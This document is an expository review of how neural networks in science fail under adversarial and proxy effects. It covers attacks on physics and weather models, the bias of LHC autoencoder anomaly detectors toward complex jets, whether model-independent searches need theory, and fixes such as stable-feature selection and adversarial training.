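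In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) trained networks on altered photographs with labels assigned by a fixed rule, then tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the non-robust features had been separate from anything people recognise, the networks should have done worse than chance. They scored 11% to 14% on most of the CIFAR-10 images, where chance is 10%, and 22% to 25% on nine ImageNet classes, where chance is 11%. At least some non-robust features therefore seem to respond to small parts of visible things, such as a cat's whiskers. The effect on CIFAR-10 is slight, so these visible details may explain only a few non-robust features.

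Nakkiran's perturbations fooled only one network, which shows that they were products of that network. Ordinary attacks often fooled other networks too, but they could still have exploited a trace that the camera or image compression left in the training images the networks shared.

The biomedical study shows that the question arises for scientific data but doesn't answer it, because changing pixels until a network changes its diagnosis alters only the image, not the patient. Scanning the same tissue slide with two scanners would be more informative, since a pattern that belongs to the tissue should appear in both images. Treating the tissue and checking whether the pattern changes would be even more informative.

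### Attacks on models in the physical sciences

*Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, July 2026) reported that small, structured perturbations disrupted predictions in five fields, and that the networks failed differently in each. The group's 2024 preprint describes experiments in the same fields.

| Task | Change to the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
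| Weather forecasting | About 5% | Attacks produced false wind patterns and larger errors; random changes had little effect |
| Energy and forces in methane | About 1% of atomic coordinates | Large errors after random changes, larger after attacks |
| Air pressure on a wing | 3% of surface coordinates | Errors mostly below 10% after random changes, up to 20% after attacks |
| Properties of hot quark matter | 0.005 or 0.01 GeV in temperature | Attacks usually did more damage than random changes, but not at every temperature |
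| Choosing a phone's radio beam | About 5% of signal strength | Attack cut the data rate from 2.2 to 1.6 megabits per second |

The methane test has the best control. Moving an atom changes the true energy, so the researchers recalculated it with a conventional quantum-mechanical program and compared the network's prediction with the new value. However, they had trained this network on only 160 atomic arrangements, and it also did badly after random changes, which suggests it was a generally weak model.

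In the weather test, the researchers altered the data at every step of the forecast, which is more severe than an error in the initial observations. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so a conventional weather model would react strongly to some small changes too. Even under attack, the phone network performed about as well as the conventional method it was meant to replace. The study shows that attacks work on much more than photographs, but it doesn't show that these networks are more fragile than every alternative.

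### Changes that pass the usual checks in particle physics

Particle physicists train many of their networks on simulated collisions and then apply them to real ones. Because the simulations are imperfect, they compare simulated and real data one quantity at a time. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) warned that these checks may be inadequate for networks with hundreds of inputs.

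They simulated jets from the decay of a Z boson, a known heavy particle, and trained two networks to pick them out from ordinary jets. One received the momentum and direction of up to 64 pieces of each jet, about 200 numbers in all. The other used only four quantities that physicists already understand, such as the jet's mass. If a network keeps a fraction ε_S of the signal and ε_B of the background, it multiplies the statistical significance of the signal by

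ε_S / √ε_B.

The first network reached a factor of about 2.5 and the second about 1.5.

Nachman and Shimmin then imagined a demon that alters each jet before the detector records it, and trained another network to do this. It could change the pieces of a jet by no more than about 2%, and had to leave the mass, momentum and network score of background jets nearly unchanged. The altered data passed the usual comparisons in a region with little signal. Yet the first network's sensitivity was about 25% lower than physicists would have expected, and the second's about 15% lower. With the first network, a signal expected to reach 5 standard deviations, the usual threshold for a discovery, would reach only 3.75. Because significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, physicists would need about 1.8 times as much data to make up the loss.

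The more detailed network was nearly immune to this attack when the researchers stopped its training at the point where it only matched the simpler one's performance. They suspect that the extra information that improves its performance is also more fragile, although some networks with different random starting weights did not follow this pattern.

The usual checks of single variables and pairs can miss a change. For example, let a and b each be +1 or −1 at random, and let c = a × b. Each of the three is +1 half the time, and no two are correlated, just as if all three were independent. A network can use the relation between them, but a person will notice it only by looking at all three together. With 200 inputs, that means checking over 1.3 million triples, compared with 19,900 pairs.

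*Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (2026) constructs perturbations that stay within experimental uncertainties and preserve each quantity's distribution and the linear correlations between quantities. These perturbations still measurably changed the performance of large classifiers. The study also retrains classifiers on a mixture of ordinary and altered data, and uses the resulting difference in performance on ordinary data to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the model itself. The German Physical Society (DPG) programme *Data, AI, Computing, Electronics VII* (2026) lists a talk on a similar attack, Preservattack, and another on training with attacks at IceCube, a neutrino observatory at the South Pole.

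### Does the worst case matter when nature is not an adversary?

This fragility may hardly matter in practice, because random errors almost never line up in the worst direction. In the example with 10,000 measurements, an attacker who moves each by 0.06 shifts the sum by 600. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 6. For a sum of n equally weighted inputs, the worst-case shift is √n times the typical shift. Zhang and colleagues point out that random noise is more likely to coincide with an attack when there are few inputs. With one input, such as the temperature of quark matter, noise moves it in the same direction as the attack half the time, but the attack is then no larger than ordinary noise.

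Training with attacks protects a network against the worst case, but it lowered accuracy on the tissue slides by more than 12 points. Networks trained this way can also do worse than ordinary ones under other changes, such as artificial fog in photographs. A hospital that always uses the same scanner might reasonably prefer the more accurate network.

The opposing argument is that many scientific errors are systematic. If a calibration error raises all 10,000 measurements by 0.03, their sum rises by 300. The sum then averages zero in negative cases, and the network gets half of them wrong. No adversary chose this error, and the noise in any one measurement is over 30 times larger. However, the damage depends on how the error aligns with the network's weights. If half of the measurements rise with the label and half fall, and the network weights them accordingly, the same calibration error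 cancels out. Errors in a simulation can also affect many inputs together. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) argues that fragility matters even more in science than in industry because scientists increasingly see their data through these models.

Scientists can also act as adversaries by accident. A chemist who searches millions of molecules for the one with the highest predicted binding is searching for inputs that raise the network's output. Some of the top-scoring molecules will bind well, but others will score highly only because of the network's errors.

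Nachman and Shimmin accept that nobody is deliberately altering the data to fool the network, so they use a successful attack to show how bad an unknown error of a certain kind could be, not how bad it is likely to be. A failed attack is reassuring, but a better one might succeed. This seems the right way to use these tests, and their importance then depends on what else researchers can check. If an astronomer can compare a network's classifications with known galaxies from the same telescope, that comparison will be more informative than an attack. A physicist looking for a new particle has no confirmed examples to compare with, so an unexplained failure under attack is a much stronger reason to distrust the network.

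## A worked case: searching for unknown particles in collider data

Particle physicists have built neural networks that look for new particles without being given examples of them. From 2018, a design called the autoencoder seemed to do this well. In 2021, a simple test showed that it was mostly responding to how complicated its input was.

### Jets and jet images

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN collides protons up to a billion times a second. According to Boge and de Regt in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, fast filters called triggers cut the data from about a petabyte per second to a few hundred megabytes per second, less than a millionth of the total. Physicists compare the remaining data with the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and forces. They expect to find something beyond this theory because it does not explain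 dark matter or the masses of neutrinos. *Anomaly Detection & Unsupervised Learning at the LHC* reports that over a decade of searches has found no definitive sign of anything beyond it.

Most searches start from a theory that predicts a specific particle. Physicists simulate the particle, train a classifier to separate its traces from those of known processes, and apply the classifier to real data. This is usually the most sensitive way to find that particle, but the classifier may miss a different one. Nobody can run a separate search for every conceivable particle, and physicists may not have thought of the right theory. They therefore also want searches that can detect many different particles, even if these searches are less sensitive to each one.

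Many of these searches look at jets. A jet is the spray of particles that a quark or gluon turns into after a collision, because it cannot travel far on its own. Most jets come from light quarks or gluons. Physicists call these QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together. A top quark, the heaviest known particle, often decays into three lighter quarks. If it is moving fast enough, their three sprays merge into a single wide jet.

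Each pixel in a jet image represents a direction, and its brightness is the momentum, at right angles to the beam, of the particles that went that way. Physicists centre each jet, rotate it to a standard orientation and scale the pixel values to sum to 1. The images are mostly empty, with 10 to 70 non-zero pixels out of 1,600 in one typical study. On average, QCD jets have one bright clump and top jets have three, though individual jets are harder to tell apart.

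### How an autoencoder flags anomalies

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f, which compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and a decoder g, which tries to rebuild the image from that list. If x̂ = g(f(x)) is the rebuilt image and n is the number of pixels, training lowers the mean squared error

L(x) = (1/n) Σ_i (x_i − x̂_i)².

A short list cannot store every possible image, so the network has to exploit regularities in its training images. If it trains only on QCD jets, it should rebuild new QCD jets well and other jets badly. Physicists can then use L(x) as an anomaly score and flag every jet that scores above a threshold.

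Top jets are a convenient test case because they can be simulated. Physicists train the autoencoder on QCD jets alone and treat top jets as if nobody had discovered them. A common measure of success is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous jet scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

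In *QCD or What?*, Heimel, Kasieczka and colleagues (2018) reached an AUC of about 0.89 with jet images and 0.92 with lists of the particles' energies and momenta. In the same month, Farina, Nakai and Shih (2018), in *Searching for New Physics with Deep Autoencoders*, compressed images of 1,369 pixels into six numbers. A threshold that rejected 99% of QCD jets kept 19% of top jets, which raised the ratio of top jets to QCD jets 19-fold.

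Farina and colleagues also checked whether this performance was robust. Real data might already contain the unknown particle, so they mixed top jets into the training set. Even when top jets made up 10% of the training set, a threshold that rejected 99% of QCD jets still kept about 10% of top jets. In a sample with the same mixture, about half of the flagged jets would be top jets. They also tested the autoencoder on jets from a second simulation program, which models the formation of jets differently. The thresholds that had rejected 90% and 99% of QCD jets now rejected 87% and 98%, and kept slightly more top jets.

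They concluded that the autoencoder had mostly learned fundamental features of jets. But a network that responded to complexity would also have passed both tests, because top jets are more complicated than QCD jets in both simulation programs and remain so when some top jets are in the training set.

The 2018 studies showed some signs of trouble. Farina and colleagues also looked for gluinos, hypothetical partners of the gluon, with a mass over 400 times that of a proton. At a threshold that rejected 90% of QCD jets, their deep convolutional autoencoder kept 77% of gluino jets, while principal component analysis, a much simpler linear method, kept 98%. The linear method did well because its error closely followed the jet's mass, and gluino jets are heavy.

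Heimel and colleagues found a similar dependence on mass, which could lead to a false discovery. Physicists often look for a new particle as a bump in an otherwise smooth distribution of masses. The QCD jets in their simulation had a peak near 50 GeV, but the 5% with the highest anomaly scores had one near 200 GeV. The autoencoder had created a bump out of ordinary jets. To prevent this, they trained a second network to infer the jet's mass from the autoencoder's output, and changed the autoencoder's loss to

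L = L_auto − λ L_adv,

where L_adv is the second network's error and λ sets its importance. Because of the minus sign, the autoencoder does better when its output gives away less about the mass.

Farina and colleagues found that the error of their convolutional autoencoder hardly depended on mass above about 300 GeV, so they could look for a gluino bump there. After they removed 99.9% of QCD jets, the ratio of gluino to QCD jets rose from about 4% to about 25%.

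Physicists knew to check for mass because it is central to how they look for particles. They paid less attention to complexity, although Heimel and colleagues had noticed that top jets contain more particles than QCD jets and that one could identify top jets from the number of particles alone. Heimel and colleagues also listed control over "the exact physics question which the network answers" among the main difficulties of using deep learning at the LHC.

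### Exchanging the ordinary and the anomalous jets

Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021), in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*, swapped the two kinds of jet, training an autoencoder on top jets and testing whether it flagged QCD jets as anomalies. An autoencoder that learns what its training data look like should be able to detect either kind of jet after training on the other. They used 100,000 training jets in each case and kept the design and settings the same.

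With QCD jets as the ordinary class, the AUC was 0.912, which agreed with the earlier results. With top jets as the ordinary class, it was 0.365, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Each figure is an average over four autoencoders with different starting weights. The four scores in the exchanged test all lay between 0.345 and 0.389, so unlucky starting weights cannot explain the failure. Although the exchanged autoencoders had trained only on top jets, when given one jet of each kind they rebuilt the QCD jet better nearly two times out of three.

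Finke and colleagues suggest two measures for such a test. If A is the AUC in the original test and A′ is the AUC after the exchange, they are

A + A′ − 1 and A − A′.

The first measure is zero for an anomaly score that ignores its training, such as a count of nonzero pixels. Such a score ranks every pair of jets the same way in both tests, so it gets a pair wrong in one test whenever it gets it right in the other, and A′ = 1 − A. For the autoencoders, the first measure was 0.28, so training did make some difference. The second was 0.55, which indicates a strong preference for one kind of anomaly.

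### Why squared error rewards bright pixels

The preference comes partly from the loss function, as an image with only two pixels can illustrate. Suppose their brightnesses are 0.9 and 0.1. One autoencoder rebuilds the bright pixel perfectly and leaves the dim one black, so its mean squared error is

(0² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.005.

Another rebuilds the dim pixel perfectly but makes the bright one 20% too dark, at 0.72. Its error is

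(0.18² + 0²)/2 = 0.0162.

Training will favour the autoencoder that lost the dim pixel entirely, because its error is less than a third that of the one that got both pixels roughly right.

Suppose that an autoencoder has learned to rebuild only the brightest pixel of any image. For a jet with brightnesses 0.9 and 0.1, its error is 0.1²/2 = 0.005. For an evenly split jet, with brightnesses 0.5 and 0.5, the error is 0.5²/2 = 0.125, or 25 times as large. A detector that flags jets with high error would therefore find every split jet if split jets are the anomaly, but would get every case wrong if they are the ordinary class.

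The real autoencoders behaved much like this. Finke and colleagues tracked how one of them rebuilt a top jet during training. After one pass through the data, it produced roughly the average top jet. After ten, it rebuilt a blurred version of the brightest pixels. After about 100, it rebuilt the four brightest pixels very well but still failed to rebuild most of the dim ones. Further training hardly helped, probably because learning to rebuild the dim pixels would at first have made the bright ones worse.

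An autoencoder like this reconstructs simple images more accurately. When it was trained on QCD jets, its error rose steeply with the number of non-zero pixels, and top jets have more of these on average. Even among jets with the same number of non-zero pixels, QCD jets were easier to reconstruct, because the clumps in top jets are arranged more intricately. Training on top jets improved its reconstruction of top jets, but it still reconstructed QCD jets more accurately.

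An autoencoder that reconstructs jets poorly can therefore be a good detector of top jets. Because it flags jets by their reconstruction error, it would flag nothing if it reconstructed every jet perfectly. Physicists cannot judge an anomaly detector by how well it reconstructs images, or by how well it finds one kind of anomaly.

Whether complexity is a proxy depends on what the physicist is looking for. Top jets are more complicated than QCD jets because of how top quarks decay, so the autoencoder's bias toward complicated jets is useful for finding particles with complicated decays, as Finke and colleagues point out. Complexity becomes a proxy when the physicist claims to be looking for anything unusual, because an unknown particle might produce simple jets. Finke and colleagues mention a hypothetical kind of dark matter that interacts strongly with itself, whose jets this autoencoder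 could not detect.

This experiment is the main case behind Boge's worry about inadvertent misalignment. His account of the failure contains a small error, though his worry does not depend on it. He writes that the exchanged autoencoder had learned to rebuild arbitrarily complex images, but Finke and colleagues found that it still rebuilt complex images badly. It failed because it rebuilt simple images better, even though it had never trained on them.

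### Repairs to the autoencoder

Finke and colleagues tried two repairs. One was to brighten the dim pixels before training. They replaced each brightness with its square root, its fourth root or a logarithmic function of it, then rescaled the image so that its pixels added up to 1 again. In the two-pixel example, the fourth root turns 0.9 and 0.1 into about 0.63 and 0.37. Losing the dim pixel now produces an error of 0.067, while making the bright one 20% too dark produces an error of 0.008.

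The other repair, by Finke and colleagues, was to blur the original and rebuilt images before comparing them, because mean squared error penalises small shifts in position too heavily. If an image has a single bright pixel and the autoencoder puts it one place to the side, a person would call the result nearly right. With two pixels, the original is (1, 0) and the rebuilt image is (0, 1), which gives an error of 1, twice the 0.5 for a completely black image. The blur gives a neighbouring pixel about 0.44 of the original brightness. Counting only these two pixels, the near miss then has an error of 0.32 and the black image 0.60.

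The table gives the AUC for both directions of the test.

| Brightness of pixels | Loss | Top jets as anomalies | QCD jets as anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Squared error | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Square root | Squared error | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Fourth root | Squared error | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| Logarithmic | Squared error | 0.840 | 0.662 |
| All non-zero pixels equal | Squared error | 0.404 | 0.704 |
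| Original | Blurred | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| Square root | Blurred | 0.897 | 0.623 |
| Logarithmic | Blurred | 0.671 | 0.653 |

Several of the repaired autoencoders did better than guessing both at finding top jets among QCD jets and at the reverse, but none did well at both. These results overstate the improvement, because the repairs largely reversed the bias toward simple images instead of removing it. Brightening the dim pixels made images with few pixels harder to rebuild, so simple images now tended to have higher error. With the fourth root, the autoencoder trained on top jets rebuilt them better than QCD jets with the same number of pixels only when that number was below about 40, and the difference was small. When QCD jets were the anomaly, no version with ordinary squared error did better than flagging jets with few non-zero pixels.

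Boge cites three later studies as further grounds for pessimism, but not all of them support it. One that does is a 2022 study by Fraser and colleagues, which tested variational autoencoders. These compress each image into a probability distribution instead of a fixed list of numbers. The best settings for finding one kind of particle were not the best for another, and the settings that best represented ordinary jets were not always the best for finding anomalies.

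Dillon and colleagues made more progress in 2023 with a normalized autoencoder, which converts the error into a probability,

p(x) = exp(−L(x)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(−L) over all possible images. Training raises the probability of the training jets. Since all the probabilities have to add up to 1, the network can no longer succeed by rebuilding everything well, and has to rebuild other images badly. This autoencoder found top jets among QCD jets and QCD jets among top jets, so it fixed the failure that the class exchange had exposed. It could still prefer some kinds of anomaly that neither class represents.

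Also in 2023, Buss and colleagues compared several methods that define an anomaly as a jet with a low probability. They tested the methods on jets from two hypothetical kinds of dark matter, chosen because they are hard to find, and the methods had different strengths and weaknesses.

### Does a robust search need a theory?

Physicists who define anomalies by their probability still have to choose how to record the data, because probability density depends on that choice. Suppose a quantity x is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a physicist records y = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√y), which is ten times as high at y = 0.01 as at y = 1. Events with x close to 1 now look unusual, although the events are the same. The fourth root had a similar effect on the jet images. It loses no information, but it lowered one AUC by 17 points and raised the other by 32. Physicists choose how to record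 the data partly based on what they know about jets.

Boge, Michael Krämer and Christian Zeitnitz, whose 2026 paper concerns the conflict between model-independence and robustness, presented the argument in outline at a workshop in 2024. Krämer is also one of the physicists behind the class-exchange experiment. Their abstract, in UDNN's *Epistemological Issues of Machine Learning in Science*, supports the following reconstruction:

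1. Deep networks respond to subtle features that people often cannot make out. Anomaly detection uses this sensitivity, which could lead to discoveries.
2. The same sensitivity makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, so it takes skill to tell a credible output from a fluke.
3. A network can therefore deliver genuine discoveries only if it meets a comprehensive standard of performance robustness.
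4. Meeting that standard limits how free of theory the search can be.

The first two steps are well supported, and the third seems right for any claim that rests on the network's output. The fourth is controversial. Boge and de Regt state it more cautiously, writing that robust performance is unlikely without significant reliance on theory. They expect most discoveries of new phenomena with machine learning to come from methods that combine it with theory.

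One reason to accept the fourth step is that an anomaly detector has to ignore some changes and react to others. It should ignore a small error in the particle detector's calibration and react to a new particle, even if both slightly alter the same pixels. Because the data aren't labeled to distinguish the two, physicists have to decide which changes matter, using what they know about the particle detector and about ordinary collisions.

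Physicists also need concepts to find out what a network relies on. Boge and de Regt describe a 2018 experiment in which Chang and colleagues used a network to detect a hypothetical heavy particle. The researchers had not given the network the mass that physicists calculate from the particle's decay products. When they reweighted the simulated collisions so that every mass was equally common, the network could no longer detect the particle. It had evidently learned to calculate the mass, or something equivalent, from its inputs. The other distributions that the researchers plotted changed only slightly, so a physicist without the concept of mass might not have noticed that anything was missing, and could not have designed the test.

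All this theory concerns known physics, and physicists can use what they know about detectors and QCD jets without assuming anything about the new particle. If model-independence only means not assuming a particular theory of what will be found, the argument leaves much of it intact. Assumptions about the new particle can still enter unnoticed, however. The 2018 autoencoders were not intended to search only for complicated jets, but their loss function had that effect. To check for such a preference, physicists have to test the anomaly detector on examples, which requires deciding what an unknown particle might resemble.

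It therefore makes more sense to treat model-independence as a matter of degree, as some philosophers do. A search can also be independent in one respect and dependent in another. One search might simulate ordinary collisions with the Standard Model but make few assumptions about the new particle. Another might learn what ordinary collisions look like from the data but assume that the new particle produces a narrow bump in a mass distribution, so neither is more independent overall. In a related point, Beauchemin and Staley think exploratory searches at the LHC can be distinguished from targeted ones only by how their aims shape their procedures. In a talk on anomaly detection, the physicist Grosso used the phrase "never ending struggle" to describe the choice between inclusiveness and assumptions.

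Koberinski, in *Searching high and low*, is more optimistic about searches of this kind. The lack of discoveries at the LHC has made it less likely that physicists will soon produce a new particle and detect it directly. He argues that less direct strategies, including precision measurement and machine learning, can also lead to discoveries if physicists interpret the results with effective field theory. This framework adds terms to the Standard Model to represent the effects of particles too heavy to produce. In symbols,

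ℒ = ℒ_SM + Σ_i c_i O_i / Λ^(d_i − 4).

Here ℒ_SM is the Standard Model's formula, each O_i is a possible new interaction, c_i is its strength, Λ is roughly the energy at which the new particles would appear, and d_i determines how quickly the effect shrinks as Λ grows. For many of the most important terms d_i is 6, so collisions at a tenth of Λ would show effects of about 1%. If the measurements can only be explained with a nonzero c_i, physicists have found something new, even if they do not know which particle is responsible.

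This answers the worry that an anomaly without a theory would mean nothing. It helps less with the autoencoder's problem, because before physicists can translate an anomaly into values of c_i, they have to know that it comes from the collisions and not from the loss function or a flaw in the simulation. Effective field theory is also best suited to particles that are too heavy for the collider to produce, whereas the autoencoder searches look for jets from particles that it does produce. Koberinski argues that effective field theory and direct searches have different advantages and together make the search more exhaustive.

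### Searches in real collider data

Physicists who search real data have several ways to avoid relying on an autoencoder's error alone. Amram divides methods for selecting unusual collisions into outlier detection, to which autoencoders belong, and weak supervision. In weak supervision, physicists train a classifier to distinguish the real data from a reference sample that contains, as nearly as possible, only ordinary collisions. If a share s of the real data comes from a new particle, and p_S and p_B are the probability densities for new and ordinary collisions, then

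p_data(x) / p_B(x) = 1 − s + s · p_S(x) / p_B(x).

The left-hand side rises whenever p_S/p_B does, so an ideal classifier would rank collisions in the same order as one trained on labelled examples of the new particle. This order doesn't depend on whether the particle's jets are simpler or more complicated than ordinary ones, or on how physicists record the data. For example, replacing x with x² multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

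Weak supervision needs a very accurate reference sample. Suppose the new particle accounts for one collision in 1,000, and some type of jet is 100 times as common among its collisions as among ordinary ones. The ratio for that type is then 0.999 + 0.1, or about 1.1. A reference sample with roughly 10% too few such jets would produce the same excess without any new particle, and the classifier would learn to recognise the flaw. Weak supervision also needs many collisions from the new particle. It cannot assess a single collision, so triggers, which must decide within moments what to keep, have to use outlier detection. A bias toward complex jets would do the most damage in triggers, because nobody can recover the simple jets they discard.

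Physicists can build an accurate reference sample from the data. Sommerhalder (2024) presents a method called CATHODE, which combines a generative model with a classifier. Physicists choose a range of masses in which to look for a new particle and train the generative model on collisions outside it. The model then produces artificial examples of ordinary collisions in the chosen range, and the classifier compares them with the real collisions there. This avoids many simulation errors, but it assumes that the new particle's collisions are concentrated in a narrow range of masses and that ordinary collisions change smoothly with mass.

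Researchers have also tried to improve the features that detectors use. *Robust Anomaly Detection for Particle Physics Using Multi-Background Representation Learning* (2024) trains a network on several kinds of ordinary collision instead of one, so that it can learn from the differences between them. The study uses "robustness" in a narrower sense than either discussed here, to mean that the anomaly score should not depend on a quantity such as mass. Grosso's approach also starts with known kinds of collision. It trains a network on labelled examples to tell them apart, then uses a statistical test to compare the learned features of the data with those of a reference sample. Both approaches use known physics to decide which features matter, so they would miss a new particle that differs from known ones only in other features.

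In 2025, the CMS collaboration, which runs one of the two large general-purpose detectors at the LHC, published a search for a new particle with a mass between 1.8 and 6 TeV that decays into two jets with an unusual internal structure. The physicists combined several kinds of anomaly detection, including unsupervised methods, weakly supervised methods, and methods that used simulated examples of possible new particles. After selecting the unusual jets, they looked for a bump in the distribution of the jet pairs' combined masses. They found no significant excess over the expected background.

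A bump hunt guards against false discoveries even when physicists do not know which features the network uses. An autoencoder that tends to select complicated jets will pick out many ordinary ones, but these will not form a narrow bump in the combined mass as long as the selection does not depend on that mass. A bump hunt cannot recover particles that the network missed. Using several methods helps with this, because a weakly supervised classifier may pick out a particle that an autoencoder misses.

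CMS also simulated a variety of possible particles, many of which nobody had looked for before, and measured how well the search would have found each one. The anomaly detection methods were considerably more sensitive to a range of these particles than conventional untargeted searches.

Such simulations are necessary to interpret a search that finds nothing. The largest production rate that a search leaves open is

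σ_max = N_max / (𝓛 · ε),

where N_max is the largest number of selected collisions that could have gone unnoticed, 𝓛 measures the amount of data, and ε is the fraction of the particle's collisions that the search selects. CMS had 138 units of data (inverse femtobarns). If 30 collisions could have gone unnoticed and the search selects 20% of a certain particle's collisions, the limit is about 1.1 femtobarns. If it selects only 0.5% because the particle's jets look simple, the limit is about 43, and the particle could be 40 times as common without anyone having seen it. For a particle that nobody has simulated, ε is unknown, and the search sets no definite limit at all.

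## What to do when feature robustness fails

A team that discovers its model relies on a proxy can sometimes keep the model. The easiest response is to change what the team claims about the model, and the most demanding is to test its finding by experiment. Between these extremes, the team can change the inputs, data, training procedure or network design.

### Narrowing the claim

The team can keep the model and claim only that it predicts well under the conditions tested. For example, the team can report that the classifier that follows P is 95% accurate in laboratories 1 and 2. This option keeps the model's accuracy, but the team gives up any claim about the phenomenon or about laboratories that work differently.

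Users of the model then need to know when they have left the tested range. The simplest check is to label a few cases at each new site. Suppose the team tests 20 cases and rejects the model if it gets 15 or fewer right. The team would have only about a 0.3% chance of rejecting a model that is still 95% accurate, and a more than 99% chance of rejecting one that has dropped to 50%. Smaller drops in accuracy take many more cases to detect. The team also has to repeat the check, because technicians can change their methods at any time.

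### Removing suspect inputs

If the team knows what the proxy is, they can remove it from the input. Without P, the best classifier uses C, which lowers accuracy by five percentage points in laboratories 1 and 2 but raises it by 40 in laboratory 3. With images, the team can mask a region, such as the corner that contains a hospital's marker.

After the team removes a proxy, the remaining inputs may still reveal it. The team can check by training a second model to predict the proxy from those inputs. If this model does no better than chance, the removal has probably worked, but if it does much better, the original model may still be able to use the proxy.

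When nobody knows which features are proxies, researchers can keep only those that stay the same when conditions change. Medical physicists identify these stable features by scanning phantoms, objects that stand in for patients. A phantom does not change between scans, so any change in a measured feature must come from the scanner, its settings or how someone outlined the phantom in the image.

*Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026) scanned a phantom made of 16 pieces of fruit, of four types, with five MRI protocols that produce images with different contrast. It used standard formulas to calculate 107 features of shape, brightness and texture. It then trained classifiers made of decision trees, not deep networks, on three sets of features: eight that were stable across protocols, those that were stable within a particular protocol, and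 all 107.

All three selections did about equally well under familiar conditions. When the protocol or the outlines changed, the eight features kept substantially more of their predictive power. The study's preprint, *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (2025), reports an F1 score of 0.86 with the eight features and 0.29 with all 107 when models were trained on one protocol and tested on the others with rotated outlines. But the training protocol mattered a great deal, and with a different one even the eight features scored only 0.30 to 0.41.

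Restricting the inputs therefore reduced performance little or not at all under familiar conditions and improved it greatly elsewhere. However, 16 pieces of fruit are a small sample even when scanned repeatedly, and the researchers call their findings hypothesis-generating. If they chose the eight features for their stability across the same five protocols used in the tests, a sixth protocol would be a fairer test. Most of the eight features also measure shape or simple brightness statistics. Shape helps tell fruit apart, but it might not reveal whether a tumour is malignant.

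Stability is easier to establish than relevance. *Feature Robustness and Diagnostic Capabilities of Convolutional Neural Networks Against Radiomics Features* (2022) compares features across three CT scanners and reports that 77% of a deep network's features were stable, compared with 41% of those calculated by standard formulas. This is encouraging for deep networks, but only as evidence of stability. The better evidence of relevance is that 122 of the network's 256 features differed between two kinds of liver tumour in 60 patients, when only about 13 would be expected to differ by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

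Hosseini, Hajianfar and colleagues (2025), in *Robust vs. Non-robust radiomic features*, tested how restricting a model to robust features affects predictions for real patients. They put a motor under a lung phantom to imitate breathing and selected the features that motion changed least. They then used these features to predict whether lung cancer had invaded nearby vessels in 126 patients. The best model had an AUC of 0.95 with all 105 features and 0.92 with only the motion-resistant ones. With this many patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.02, so the true drop may be smaller or larger. Accuracy rose from 67% to 86%, probably because of a better threshold, since the AUC fell and does not depend on the threshold. All the scans came from the same type of scanner, so the study does not show how much the restriction would help on a different one.

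The MRI study also found that the models' probabilities became unreliable sooner than their answers did. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, reached 0.4, as it would for a model that is 90% confident but right half the time. The preprint had described calibration as stable, but the published version reversed that conclusion. A team that has narrowed its claim should therefore not rely on low confidence to show users that a case is outside the tested range.

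### Collecting data in which the proxy fails

The team can also collect data in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. Ideally, technicians in every laboratory would choose how to prepare each sample at random. P would then agree with the label half the time in each laboratory, so using it would not help a network predict the label, even if the network could recognise which laboratory an image came from.

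To check the result, the team can collect new samples the same way and measure accuracy separately on cases where P agrees with the label and cases where it does not. A classifier that uses C is right in 90% of both groups, whereas one that follows P is right in 100% of the first group and 0% of the second.

Besides being expensive, this reduces accuracy as much as removing P does. It also works only for proxies that researchers have thought of and can control. For example, a hospital can randomize which scanner each patient gets but not the patient's age.

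Collecting more varied data is easier than randomising. According to the preprint of the MRI study, models that used the eight stable features and were trained on one protocol lost an average of 31% of their performance under changed conditions. The loss fell to 22% with two protocols, 15% with three, 11% with four and 8% with all five. Since training on all five left no unfamiliar protocols, the remaining 8% presumably reflects changes in the outlines.

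Training on all five protocols also made feature selection less important in one of the tests. With rotated outlines, the average F1 score was 0.81 for the eight selected features and about 0.80 for all 107. When the outlines covered only part of each fruit, the eight features still had a clear advantage, at 0.68 compared with 0.53.

A team may not have to retrain its network from scratch. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) cites evidence that networks often learn the relevant features even when they favour a proxy. Brief further training on data without the proxy can then reduce their reliance on it.

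### Training against attacks

To train networks that resist attacks on biomedical images, Mouton and colleagues used a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

error on the original image + β × difference between the outputs for the original and attacked images.

They set β, the weight on stability, to 5. Constructing each attack took ten calculations, so this kind of training needs roughly ten times as much computation as usual. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points.

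The loss of accuracy from adversarial training can be smaller in particle physics. *Improving Robustness of Jet Tagging Algorithms with Adversarial Training* (2022) compares an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Both distinguish charm-quark jets from jets of lighter particles, and both had an AUC of about 0.76 on ordinary data. A moderate attack reduced performance by 21% for the ordinary network and by 8.2% for the adversarially trained one. *HHH Whitepaper* (2024) describes a similar result for DeepJet, a network with 650 inputs that the CMS collaboration uses to identify jets. A network could achieve these scores under attack with or without changing the features it relies on.

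Saliency maps give some evidence that adversarial training changes a network's features. Mouton and colleagues compared maps for a CT slice of a kidney. The adversarially trained network's map highlighted relevant anatomy and changed little under attack, while the ordinary network's map looked like noise and changed markedly. But this is a single example, and any network trained to ignore small changes should have steadier gradients.

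A model that learns new features may still rely on proxies. Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks on five collections of photographs and found that these networks relied on backgrounds more than ordinary networks did. The effect was greater when training limited the total size of an attack than when it limited the change to each pixel.

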